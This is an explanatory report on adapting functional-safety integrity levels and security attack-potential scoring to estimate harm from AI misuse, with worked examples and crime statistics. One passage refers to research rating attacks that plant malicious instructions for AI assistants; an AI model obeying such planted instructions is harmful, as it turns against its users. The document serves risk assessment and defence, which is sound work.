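# Estimating the Probability of Harm When AI Risk Depends on Adversary Intent Rather Than Failure Rates

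## How functional safety turns failure rates into integrity targets

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that covers protective systems, usually electronic, that must act when something goes wrong, such as the cutoff that shuts down an overheating furnace or the airbag in a car. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the field's general standard, IEC 61508, in 1998, and the process, rail, car and machinery industries have since adapted it to their own equipment. Engineers use the standard to decide how reliable a protective system has to be, starting from an estimate of how often it will have to act.

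Engineers can routinely estimate how often a pressure valve will stick, because such valves have stuck before and plants keep records. When a person gets a working AI model to help with an attack, nothing has failed. The frequency of such attacks depends on what people want, what the model adds to their abilities, and what other obstacles they face. How much of the engineers' method still applies?

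### Terms

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Explosive gas under pressure in a tank is a hazard, and the harm is the injury or damage that follows if the gas escapes and ignites. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* reproduces the standard's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Lundteigen breaks risk down into what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences.

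A demand is an event that requires a protection to act, such as the valve on the tank's outlet sticking shut and the pressure climbing. The safety function is what the protection must then do, which here is to close the inlet before the tank bursts. A pressure sensor, a controller and a second valve might carry it out.

In AI risk, misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm while the model works as its developer built it. Uplift is the change the model makes to a person's chance of success, reach or number of attempts, compared with acting without it. A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or checking who holds an account. A safeguard corresponds roughly to a safety function and an attempt at misuse roughly to a demand, but the match is weaker than it appears.

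### From a tolerable frequency to an integrity level

Functional safety starts with a tolerable frequency, the yearly rate of a given harm that a regulator or organisation will accept, and works back to the reliability that the equipment must have. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) lists the law, guidance from the regulator, agreements between the parties, industry standards and expert advice among the inputs to that figure. The limit is normally stricter where members of the public face the danger.

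The figures vary. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often accepts the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape ways, no more than once in 10,000 years, and typically sets a limit ten times stricter for each single event that could cause the loss. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from process plants in which an event that could kill up to three people must happen less than three times in a million years. Above five deaths, an F-N curve replaces the single number. This is a line on a chart that permits a lower frequency for each larger number of deaths, and its slope reflects how much more an organisation wants to avoid one large accident than many small ones. Failure data cannot determine where the line should go, and setting it means accepting, at least on paper,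 that some people will very occasionally die.

Engineers next estimate the demand rate. *Common Misunderstandings About the Practical Application of IEC 61508* (Pearce, Catmur and Stevens, 2004) gives starting values that a team can adjust to its own plant: 0.09 failures a year for a pressure control valve (about one in eleven years), 0.5 for a level control valve and 0.001 for a pipe. Engineers then allow for exposure, the share of time that someone is close enough for the event to hurt them.

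The required risk reduction is the rate of harm without the protection divided by the tolerable frequency. Lundteigen gives the example of a tank whose pressure would exceed its design limit once in five years without protection. The company will accept this once in 10,000 years, so the protections together must make it 2,000 times rarer.

The matching measure of the equipment is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that a protection does not work when an event calls on it. For demands that arise now and then,

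accident rate = demand rate × PFD.

A function with a PFD of 0.005 fails about once in 200 demands, so with one demand a year, an accident happens about once in 200 years. Lundteigen's tank needs a PFD of 0.0005, or one failure in 2,000 demands. This could come from one very reliable function, or from a function with a PFD of 0.01 backed by a different kind of protection that fails 5% of the time, since 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if a fault in one protection doesn't affect the other.

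IEC 61508 sorts the results into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below it.

| SIL | PFD, low demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The IEC regards the lowest failure target in SIL 4 as the limit of what fairly complex systems can achieve at present. Few functions need a target close to that. Foord and colleagues describe a reasonably typical offshore gas platform where 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2.

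The table applies to protections that face no more than one demand a year. Above that rate, IEC counts dangerous failures per hour instead, because a protection in constant use meets a demand almost as soon as it breaks, so the accident rate equals its failure rate. Foord and colleagues illustrate the effect of this switch with a function that fails once in 50 years on average. The function reaches SIL 1 against a hazard that arises every two weeks but SIL 3 against one that arises once in ten years, because the fortnightly demands test it and reveal any fault early. An integrity level therefore depends on the hazard as well as the hardware.

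### The risk graph

A plant with hundreds of safety functions needs something quicker than a full calculation for each. The risk graph is a decision diagram, first introduced in a German standard, in which a team places the hazard in one category for each of four parameters and reads off the SIL where the path ends. Torres-Echeverria, in *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination*, sets out the parameters as the process industry uses them:

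- C, consequence, is the number of deaths to expect if people are in the area. The team multiplies the number of people by their vulnerability, which runs from 0.01 for a small release of flammable or toxic material to 1 for an explosion. The four categories run from minor injury to more than one death.
- F, exposure, is the share of time that people spend in the danger zone. The usual dividing line is 10%.
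- P, possibility of avoidance, concerns whether people can still get away once the protection has failed. (The number behind it is, confusingly, the chance that they cannot.) The favourable category applies only if something alerts the operator to the failure, a separate means exists to shut down or escape, and there is enough time to use it, normally more than an hour.
- W is the rate at which the unwanted event would occur without the protection.

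*An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)* describes C, F and P together as a kind of effective consequence, while W supplies the frequency. Teams estimate W as if the function under study were absent and the other protections were working. A mechanical relief valve on the tank, for instance, already lowers W, so a team that credits it again elsewhere counts it twice.

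Behind the diagram lies a short formula, which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, use to fill in its cells:

required PFD = tolerable frequency / (F × P × W).

C does not appear because it has already done its work: the worse the consequence, the lower the tolerable frequency on top.

For deliberate misuse, W is the parameter that matters most. Torres-Echeverria says to estimate it by including all the failures that can lead to the hazardous event, but a person misusing a working AI model is not a failure. Modified graphs therefore estimate W from the number of people who would try and the help they would get. The standard graph is not about to change. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists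 only updated references and alignment with the other parts as technical changes to the part that contains the graph.

### A worked example

Suppose the outlet valve on the tank sticks shut once in ten years, so W is 0.1 a year. People are near the tank 10% of the time, so F is 0.1. If the tank bursts, they cannot escape, so P is 1. The company's tolerable frequency for this harm is 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years.

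Without the protection, somebody would suffer harm 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century. The required PFD is 0.00002 / 0.01 = 0.002, so the protection must make the harm 500 times rarer, which falls in SIL 2 in the table.

The SIL is less precise than the PFD. A function with a PFD of 0.009 also belongs to SIL 2, yet it would let the harm occur 0.00009 times a year, four and a half times the tolerable rate. If an engineer specifies only "SIL 2", the supplier could deliver a function that meets the specification but exceeds the tolerable rate.

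### Why the graph needs calibration

A risk graph uses categories such as "rare" and "frequent". Calibration assigns each category a numerical range so that the result meets a stated tolerable risk. In the procedure Lundteigen and Rausand describe, the analyst chooses a tolerable frequency for each consequence category, gives values to F and P, chooses ranges for W, takes the highest value in each range, and calculates the PFD for every cell.

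One of their cells shows what can go wrong without it. The cell covers an event that would kill more than one person, where people are always present, escape is impossible and demands occur up to once in ten years. If the tolerable frequency is once in a million years, the required PFD is 0.00001, the strictest limit of SIL 4, and they mark the cell as needing more than one safety function. The example graph in the process industry's version of the standard gives only SIL 4 in the same position. A company with that tolerable frequency would underprotect its staff if it copied the example.

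Calibrated graphs err in the other direction by design. IEC describes setting the category boundaries so that even a case at the worst end of every range meets the target, an approach it calls very conservative. For the tank, the process industry's example calibration puts exposure of exactly 10% in the higher category, which counts as permanent presence, and one demand in ten years can fall into a band that reaches up to one a year. With those upper values, the required PFD is 0.00002, which is SIL 4. If the team had judged exposure to be 9% and the demand rate to be slightly under one in ten years, the same graph would have given a PFD of 0.002, which is SIL 2 and 100 times less strict.

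That helps explain why the method's results are hard to reproduce. Pearce and colleagues found that a second group assessing the same system does not always get the same result as the first, and they cite other researchers who think a different SIL is very likely. They also found companies using the example graph straight from the standard without choosing a risk criterion. The criterion matters even when the hazard stays the same. In one of their examples, a furnace tube that could rupture needs SIL 1 protection on a plant with three potentially fatal hazards but SIL 3 on a plant with a hundred, because each hazard on the second plant gets a smaller share of the total risk the company will accept.

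Calibration does not fix every problem with the graph. Lundteigen and Rausand note that some versions can give a less severe event a stricter requirement than a more severe one. This is tolerable for valves and furnaces because a team that doubts the graph can do the full calculation from failure records.

### Random failures and design errors

IEC 61508 treats two kinds of failure differently. Random hardware failures come from wear and ageing in physical parts, and engineers can quantify them. If a part fails at a constant rate λ and technicians test it at intervals of T, a hidden fault lasts T/2 on average before a test finds it. The chance that the part is not working when it is needed is therefore about λT/2.

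The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) applies the idea to a protection much like the one on the tank, with three pressure transmitters, a controller and two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. The failure rates come from a data handbook and manufacturers' certificates. Each valve assembly has 2.1 dangerous hidden failures per million hours, so with a yearly test a single one would have a PFD of about 0.0092. If the two assemblies failed independently of each other, the pair would have a PFD of about 0.0001. The Association's figure for the pair is about ten times higher, at 0.00105, because it assumes that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both valves at once, and these shared failures account for nearly all of the pair's PFD.

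The whole function has a PFD of 0.00129, which meets the tank's target of 0.002. When the Association accounts for faults that tests miss, including 15% of valve faults, the PFD rises to 0.00339. The function is still SIL 2 but no longer meets the target.

Systematic failures come from mistakes such as a software bug, a wrong specification or a misplaced sensor. They are not random, because a faulty line of code gives the wrong result every time the same conditions recur, and a second identical controller runs the same faulty line. IEC accepts that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". It instead requires methods for specifying, designing, checking, documenting and modifying the system, and these requirements get stricter with each SIL. A manufacturer that meets all of them may claim the target PFD for the function as a whole.

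This concession means that the number in the table rests partly on failure statistics and partly on a judgement that careful work keeps design errors rare enough. Lundteigen says one reason the standard has levels at all is that a PFD gives engineers little guidance on how to write software, whereas a level can come with a list of required practices. Functional safety has therefore always had a way to set requirements for failures whose probability nobody can state.

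### Four assumptions behind the calculation

Calculating a safety integrity level (SIL) from a demand rate depends on four assumptions. Because these assumptions mostly hold for valves, engineers seldom dwell on them.

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives the right answer only if demands arise independently of the protection. The outlet valve meets this condition because it sticks at the same rate whether or not the tank has a shutdown system. Engineers check for physical dependence, and Lundteigen and Rausand would credit a layer of protection only if it is independent of whatever started the event. Exposure can also depend on the demand. If an operator walks over to the tank because the gauge is rising, the 10% figure understates the chance that someone is there when it bursts. When demands come from people, dependence is hard to avoid, because a safeguard may deter some of them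 and provoke others into trying many times.

Rates must also be fairly stable, because the λT/2 formula assumes a constant failure rate and the demand rate is a yearly average. Plants change over the ten to thirty years that a protection may stay in service, so owners record failures, recalculate the PFD and test more often if they need to. This corrects for slow drift, but it would not help if a rate multiplied between two reviews. The release of a stronger AI model, for example, might multiply the number of people capable of a given attack in that time.

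The past also has to be informative about the future. Handbooks can list failure rates for valves because many near-identical ones have run for many years in similar conditions. Even so, Foord and colleagues say that it is difficult to identify the frequency of every cause unless a site has excellent records of all its incidents, and that demands rarer than about one in 1,000 years are off the scale of most risk graphs. There is no such record for a type of attack that nobody has yet carried out with AI help.

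Lastly, the calculation assumes that nothing is searching for the weak point. A PFD is an average over time. The single valve assembly in the Association's example has an average PFD of 0.0092 with yearly tests, but the chance of a hidden fault is close to zero just after a test and about 0.018 just before the next. The average works for tank pressure because its rise is unrelated to the test schedule. But a person who knew the schedule could wait until the day before a test, when the chance of failure is about twice the average. The error is far larger for a design fault, which may almost never cause a failure in ordinary operation and yet work every time for someone who has found it.

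IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition's general requirements, addresses part of this problem by requiring engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards. The requirement is aimed at people who interfere with the protective equipment, rather than people who use a working product to cause harm. The draft sets no further requirements of its own for malevolent action and refers engineers to separate security standards. Security engineers have mostly rated how hard an attack is, without estimating how often one will occur.

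## Rating how hard an attack is: Common Criteria and ISO/SAE 21434

Security standards define risk much as safety standards do. *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* (Malm, Berger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of cybersecurity risk as an expected loss, which depends on how likely a particular threat is to exploit a particular weakness.

That likelihood is hard to estimate. A new payment card has no history of attacks, and an old card's history is a poor guide to what the next attacker will try. Security engineers therefore estimate how much effort an attack takes, which they can examine in a laboratory, and assume that easier attacks are more likely.

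They call this effort attack potential. The best-known way to score it comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. The evaluators' handbook is Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), also published as the standard ISO/IEC 18045. The two versions have the same content, according to *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) from the scheme's maintenance board, CCMB.

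### Five factors and their points

An evaluator works out how an attack would go, sometimes by carrying it out in full, and scores it on five factors:

- Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out.
- Expertise is general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms, hardware and attack techniques. "Multiple experts" applies only if separate steps need quite different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.
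- Knowledge of the target is information about this particular product. It runs from public documents to critical details that only a few individuals have.
- Window of opportunity is access. "Easy" means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred samples.
- Equipment is standard if anyone can readily get it, for instance by downloading it. It is specialised if a buyer can get it without undue effort, and bespoke if someone has to make it specially, if it is very expensive or if its distribution is controlled.

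| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 2 weeks 2, 1 month 4, 2 months 7, 3 months 10, 4 months 13, 5 months 15, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (attack ruled out) |
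| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The evaluator adds up the points, and a higher total means a harder attack. *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) lists the car industry's values, which are the same as those in Common Criteria for expertise, knowledge and equipment, and nearly the same for opportunity. The car industry's version has fewer steps for time, and this difference matters a good deal.

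The handbook says the numbers in its table are "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose values in between or adjust the table to the technology. Some authorities have adjusted it. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, treats access to samples of the product as a separate factor.

### What the vulnerability levels certify

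Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At each level, evaluators look for weaknesses and then try to exploit them as an attacker with a given potential would. The attacker's potential is Basic at levels 1 and 2, Enhanced-Basic at level 3, Moderate at level 4 and High at level 5. The search also gets more thorough, from checking only public information for known weaknesses at level 1 to a planned examination of all the design evidence at levels 4 and 5.

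The table shows what follows if an attack with a given total succeeds. The last column gives the corresponding rating in ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, which reverses the scale to rate how feasible an attack is.

| Points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product fails | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | 1 to 5 | High |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3 to 5 | High |
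| 14 to 19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 | Medium |
| 20 to 24 | High | 5 | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | none | Very low |

One successful attack is enough to fail a product. For example, a product being evaluated for level 5 fails if an attack rated at 21 points succeeds.

A certificate at level 3 therefore means that the evaluator found no working attack rated at 13 points or fewer. Unlike a SIL, a vulnerability level doesn't come with a failure rate, so a buyer cannot tell from it how often attackers will try or what share will succeed. The level also depends on which attacks the evaluator thought of, and it doesn't cover weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm itself.

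Evaluators pay little attention to attacks far above the level they are testing. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, explains that evaluators need to report remaining weaknesses only in the next category up, and that under the procedure they tend to disregard attacks two or more categories higher. This is a sensible way to save effort if attackers' abilities change slowly.

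### From attack path to risk value

Carmakers use the points to decide which attacks to defend against. ISO/SAE 21434 appeared in August 2021. Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (*Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, 2021) expected the industry to adopt it quickly, because a UN regulation had made risk assessment a condition for approving new vehicle types.

Engineers first list what is worth protecting in the car and what damage tampering could cause. They then work out attack paths, the sequences of steps that would lead to the damage, and rate each path's feasibility from very low to high. Separately, they rate the impact on road users' safety, finances, privacy and use of the vehicle, from negligible to severe. They combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

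*Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, by Pickford, Attale and colleagues, applies these steps to a thief who copies an electronic car key. The thief needs modified hardware and has to get within Bluetooth range of the real key. The paper gives the attack 0 points for time, 3 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 7 for equipment. The total of 14 makes the attack's feasibility medium, one point away from high. The paper rates the impact as major because the owner loses the car and any personal data in it.

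Companies can choose how to combine the two ratings. Lautenbach and colleagues propose this matrix and suggest that values of 1 and 2 are acceptable in most cases:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Severe | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The matrix gives the copied key a risk value of 4. It looks like a small risk graph, with impact in place of C and feasibility in place of W. But W is a number of events per year, and feasibility has no unit. An engineer can't divide a tolerable frequency by "medium", so they can use the risk value to rank threats but not to tell whether any of them is rare enough.

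Attack ratings also combine differently from failure rates. If several paths lead to the same damage, the easiest one sets the rating. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes a rule from EVITA, an earlier vehicle security project, for attacks that require several steps. The rating is that of the hardest step, so adding a second step that is just as hard doesn't change it. In functional safety, by contrast, two independent protections fail together far less often than either one fails alone.

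### Three permitted ways to rate feasibility

Attack potential is only one of the approaches that ISO/SAE 21434 recommends. Another borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to rank software flaws. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give its formula for exploitability:

E = 8.22 × C × V × P × U.

C stands for the complexity of the attack, V for where the attacker has to be, P for the privileges needed beforehand, and U for whether a user has to do something. Each is a number below one. The simplest approach considers only how remotely an attack can be carried out, and rates more remote attacks as more feasible.

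Only the attack-potential approach includes the attacker's skill and working time. If an AI model let a novice do an expert's work, a rating based on distance would not change, and a CVSS rating would change little unless the complexity rating changed.

Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting assess whether companies comply with the standard. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, they say that the three approaches would hardly give the same ratings, and that different experts can be expected to score the same inputs differently. They also found that companies commonly use an older model instead, called HEAVENS, which scores expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment but leaves out time on the grounds that it is secondary.

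To see whether this matters, they compared HEAVENS with the attack-potential approach for all 256 combinations of the four shared factors. The ratings agreed in 189 cases and were never more than one band apart. However, the attack-potential approach also needs a time score, which they set at half the sum of the other four. Time therefore never varied independently, so the comparison can't show what happens when AI makes an attack faster without changing the other factors.

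Practitioners have also had trouble with the inputs. Lautenbach and colleagues report that vague guidance, especially on the window of opportunity, led to long discussions and inconsistent results. Even elapsed time has several meanings. In Common Criteria, it is the time the attacker needs. Pickford and colleagues use it to mean the time since the attack was published, and Xie and Wang consider whether the weakness is already public.

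### The same attack with and without AI help

Suppose an expert could complete an attack in six months with public information, easy access and specialised equipment, and an AI model then lets a merely proficient person do it in a month.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 6 months, 17 | up to 1 month, 4 |
| Expertise | expert, 6 | proficient, 3 |
| Knowledge | public, 0 | public, 0 |
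| Window of opportunity | easy, 1 | easy, 1 |
| Equipment | specialised, 4 | specialised, 4 |
| Total | 28 | 12 |
| Feasibility | very low | high |

The attack moves from the lowest feasibility band to the highest. If its impact is major, its risk value in the matrix rises from 2, which Lautenbach and colleagues would usually accept, to 5. In Common Criteria terms, the attack potential required drops from Beyond High to Enhanced-Basic. Evaluators testing a product for level 3 could have disregarded the attack before, but now it would make the product fail.

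Time accounts for 13 of the 16 points. A faster attack alone would bring the total to 15, which is rated medium, while a lower expertise requirement alone would bring it to 25, which is still rated very low.

About half of the 16-point drop comes from the spacing of the time scores. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists the car standard's five values as 0, 1, 4, 17 and 19, and the example happens to cross the widest gap, between 4 and 17. If the five values were evenly spaced from 0 to 19, the same step would be worth 4.75 points instead of 13. The totals would then be 25.25 and 17.5, a drop of 7.75, and feasibility would rise from very low to medium.

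Common Criteria has separate scores for attacks that take up to two, three, four and five months, while ISO/SAE 21434 goes straight from one month to six. An attack that takes five weeks therefore gets 7 points under Common Criteria and 17 under ISO/SAE 21434. If an AI model cut the work from six months to five weeks, the ISO/SAE 21434 score would not change, but saving one more week would lower it by 13 points.

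To make matters worse, published versions of the time scale disagree. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10 points for six months in their account of EVITA. Röttgermann and colleagues and Pickford and colleagues give only 4 points for six months and 1 for a month, and they present these as the car standard's own values. HEAVENS 2.0, the revised model from Lautenbach and colleagues, has no time score and divides the total by its maximum, so that 1 is the easiest possible attack. Here is the example on each scale, with "easy" access counted as a "large" window in HEAVENS 2.0:

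| Time scale | Without AI | With AI | Bands moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automotive Hardware Attacks* | 28, very low | 12, high | 3 |
| Abouelnaga and Jakobs (EVITA) | 21, low | 12, high | 2 |
| Röttgermann and colleagues; Pickford and colleagues | 15, medium | 9, high | 1 |
| Lautenbach and colleagues (no time score) | 0.67, medium | 0.75, medium | 0 |

Four analysts could agree completely about the attack and about what AI adds to it, and still disagree about whether anything important had changed.

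### Scoring attackers who use AI

The example assumed that AI help lowers the scores for time and expertise and leaves the others unchanged. *SoK* (2026), a review of frontier AI and attacks on critical infrastructure, broadly supports this. It describes AI as reducing the expertise attackers need and shortening parts of the work, such as reconnaissance and adapting known exploits. They still need access to the target and the judgement to run the attack, and they have to check that it works. Attacks on industrial plants also require engineering knowledge specific to the site. The review found the strongest evidence for AI that assists people or works partly on its own, and weaker evidence for fully independent attacks.

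How far each score should fall is a matter of judgement, and experts differ. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked experts to estimate attackers' percentage chance of success if they had an AI model able to solve a given security exercise. For one exercise, an expert expected the model to save a little preparation time but add no skill, because the attackers probably had the skill already. Another expert answered 75% and then, in a second round, 30%. In the car standard, a single step in time can be worth 13 points and a single step in expertise at most 3, so it matters whether the experts are thinking of time or expertise.

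The two reductions also have to apply to the same attacker. Suppose one trial shows that experts with AI finish in a month, and another shows that proficient people with AI succeed eventually. Combining the lower time score from the first trial with the lower expertise score from the second describes a proficient person who finishes in a month, whom neither trial observed. Common Criteria warns that the factors are not independent and that skill or equipment can often replace time. A safe rating would come from watching one group do the whole attack.

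An AI model could also count as equipment, and the handbook's definitions fit fairly well. A model that anyone can download is standard equipment, and one that a developer gives only to vetted customers resembles bespoke equipment, whose distribution is controlled. If the attack in the example needed a vetted-access model, its equipment score would rise from 4 to 7 and its total from 12 to 15, which is medium. The release condition, meaning the form in which a developer makes a model available, would then directly affect the rating. The higher rating would be only as reliable as the vetting, though, and a leaked copy would bring the total back to 12.

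Other recent work shows how quickly ratings can change even without AI. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, changes in expert knowledge shift the scores for time and expertise by up to 16 points, the same as in the example. One step, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to cause a fault in a chip, receives all four feasibility ratings under different assumptions. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) rates an attack on lane keeping that no longer requires inside knowledge of the vehicle. The total falls from 21 to 8, and feasibility rises from low to high. Knowledge can account for at most 11 of those 13 points, so at least one other score must also have fallen.

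*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) adapts the car standard to attacks that plant malicious instructions for AI assistants, and changes how the score is calculated. It rates six factors, including how much the user has to do for the attack to work, on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 3, then averages them. Improving by one level in both time and expertise would move the average by a third of a point, whatever the starting levels. This removes the large jump in the time scores, but only by assuming that every step on every factor matters equally, and there is no more evidence for that assumption than for the original points.

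AI can also help with the rating. In *GARAGE* (2026), language models proposed attack paths for vehicles, and proprietary models averaged 59 out of 100 on its path score even without direct information about the attacks. People still had to check whether a path was feasible, because that required details of how the target was built. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a system called DefenseWeaver that also scores each step. Penetration tests confirmed 11 attack paths from four scenarios that had each received at least a medium rating. This is good evidence that the system finds real attacks, but it provides no evidence that attacks with a low rating are hard, which a company assumes when it leaves them undefended.

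### What the score can and cannot replace

For AI misuse, the method has two advantages over a demand rate. It needs no attack statistics, so analysts can rate an attack that nobody has yet attempted outside a laboratory. It also needs no new parameter for uplift, because help from a model lowers the scores.

Adding the points is harder to defend. It assumes that going from layman to proficient adds exactly as much difficulty as going from public to restricted information, which is the usual problem with doing arithmetic on ranks. It also hides bottlenecks, the steps that still stop most attackers whatever help they have. An attack that requires critical information known only to a few employees, but is otherwise trivial, scores 11 points and counts as highly feasible. No single factor can lower an attack's feasibility rating below medium, because the highest score for any factor is 19. The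 only exception is a window of opportunity of "none", which rules the attack out. When AI makes most steps of an attack easy but one stays very hard, the total will overstate how feasible the attack is.

Ratings also go out of date. Common Criteria recognises that this can happen when someone builds a tool that takes little expertise to use and distributes it freely. A capable AI model is such a tool for many attacks, so its release could make thousands of existing ratings wrong at once. CSEC asks evaluators to search public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed before the final report. A similar rule for AI would require them to redo the expertise and time scores when a stronger model comes out, as well as searching for newly published flaws.

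The largest omission is the number of people who want to carry out the attack. Common Criteria considers motivation but concludes that, except at the extremes, a probability of attack is difficult to derive from it. EVITA lists motives, from insurance fraud to terrorism, but analysts use them to think of possible threats, not to count attackers. An attack that thousands of car thieves would like to try and one that interests nobody can both score 12 points. If AI help makes both easier by the same amount, their ratings rise together, although only the first is likely to happen more often.

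## Estimating how many people would try

For misuse, the closest equivalent to W in the risk graph is the number of attempts:

attempts per year = actor count × attempt rate.

The actor count is the number of people or groups motivated to attempt a given kind of harm. The attempt rate is the number of attempts each one makes in a year. Ten thousand fraudsters who each try one new victim a day make 3.65 million attempts a year. A cult that tries to build a weapon once in 20 years averages 0.05 attempts a year.

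### From motive to attempt

An attacker needs a motive, some capability, and access to tools and materials, and must then decide to act. Most people with a motive never get that far. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (rosehadshar, 2022), a blog post on base rates for terrorism, compares opinion surveys with the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks. About 566,000 people in Northern Ireland had some sympathy with republican violence in 2007. Republicans carried out about 25 attacks a year there in the 2010s, or about one a year for every 23,000 sympathisers. Motive can also exist without capability. Kallenborn, who studies unconventional terrorism, finds that several violent groups have shown interest in threatening humanity's survival, but that their ambition has far exceeded their means.

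Each kind of data covers a different part of this path:

| Source | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | Sympathy with violence, a weak sign of motive | Who would act |
| Degree and income statistics | People who may have access and capability | Motive |
| Terrorism databases | Known attacks and some plots, so people who decided to act | Abandoned and unpublicised attempts |
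| Crime surveys | Incidents that households experienced | Businesses, and the number of offenders |
| Police and complaint records | Incidents that victims reported | Everything unreported |
| AI companies' misuse reports | Users whom a company caught seeking harmful help | Users it missed, and other companies' models |

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI published misuse reports in 2025 and 2026. These reports are the only source in the table that can show someone looking for a model's help before an attack. But each company chooses which cases to describe, and a rise in cases from one report to the next could mean more misuse, more users or better detection. To calculate a rate from these cases, readers would also need to know how many users the company monitors and what share of misuse its monitoring misses.

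Two companies could estimate how many actors they miss by comparing lists of those they catch. Suppose one catches 100 actors, the other catches 80, and 20 are on both lists. The first company has then caught a quarter of the second company's actors. If it catches the same share of all actors, there are about 400 in total. This works only if the actors use both companies' models and if being caught by one doesn't change the chance of being caught by the other. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers would be on neither list.

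Victims' complaints also provide evidence of AI misuse. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, the FBI's yearly report on internet crime has a section on AI for the first time. It covers 22,364 complaints (about 2% of the total) and nearly $893 million in losses (about 4%). These figures include only cases in which someone noticed the AI, and a victim may not recognise a well-made fake voice. Some of the scammers would also have succeeded without AI.

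### Cybercrime: many events, uncertain totals

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the FBI received more than a million complaints in 2025. If victims complained independently of each other, chance alone would typically change a count that large by only about 0.1%. The uncertainty comes from victims who never complain rather than from having too few cases to count.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) collects estimates of how many cybercrime victims report the crime. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre put the share at 10% to 12% of US victims, and Britain's National Crime Agency puts it at about 14%. For businesses, it seems to be 10% to 18%.

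Surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds and 817,000 computer misuse incidents in the year to June 2026. Its survey leaves out businesses and people in care homes, student halls and prisons. The ONS prefers the survey for measuring fraud and computer misuse, and police records for rarer, more serious offences such as homicide. Police figures can also change for administrative reasons. In the same year, recorded robberies of personal property fell 7%, but total recorded robbery rose 10%, mainly because police got better at recording robberies of businesses.

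Computer misuse rose 23% in a year, but it was still 54% below its level in the survey for the year to March 2017. Better tools did not steadily produce more of this crime over that period, at least against households.

Estimates of the money lost differ far more than counts of incidents:

| Estimate | Losses per year |
|---|---|
| Complaints to the FBI, 2024 | $16.6 billion |
| FBI figure scaled to the world, if victims report 90% of losses | $70 billion |
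| FBI figure scaled to the world, if victims report 10% of losses | $630 billion |
| Lukosiute and colleagues' own estimate | $500 billion (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) |
| Cybersecurity Ventures, 2025 | $10.5 trillion |

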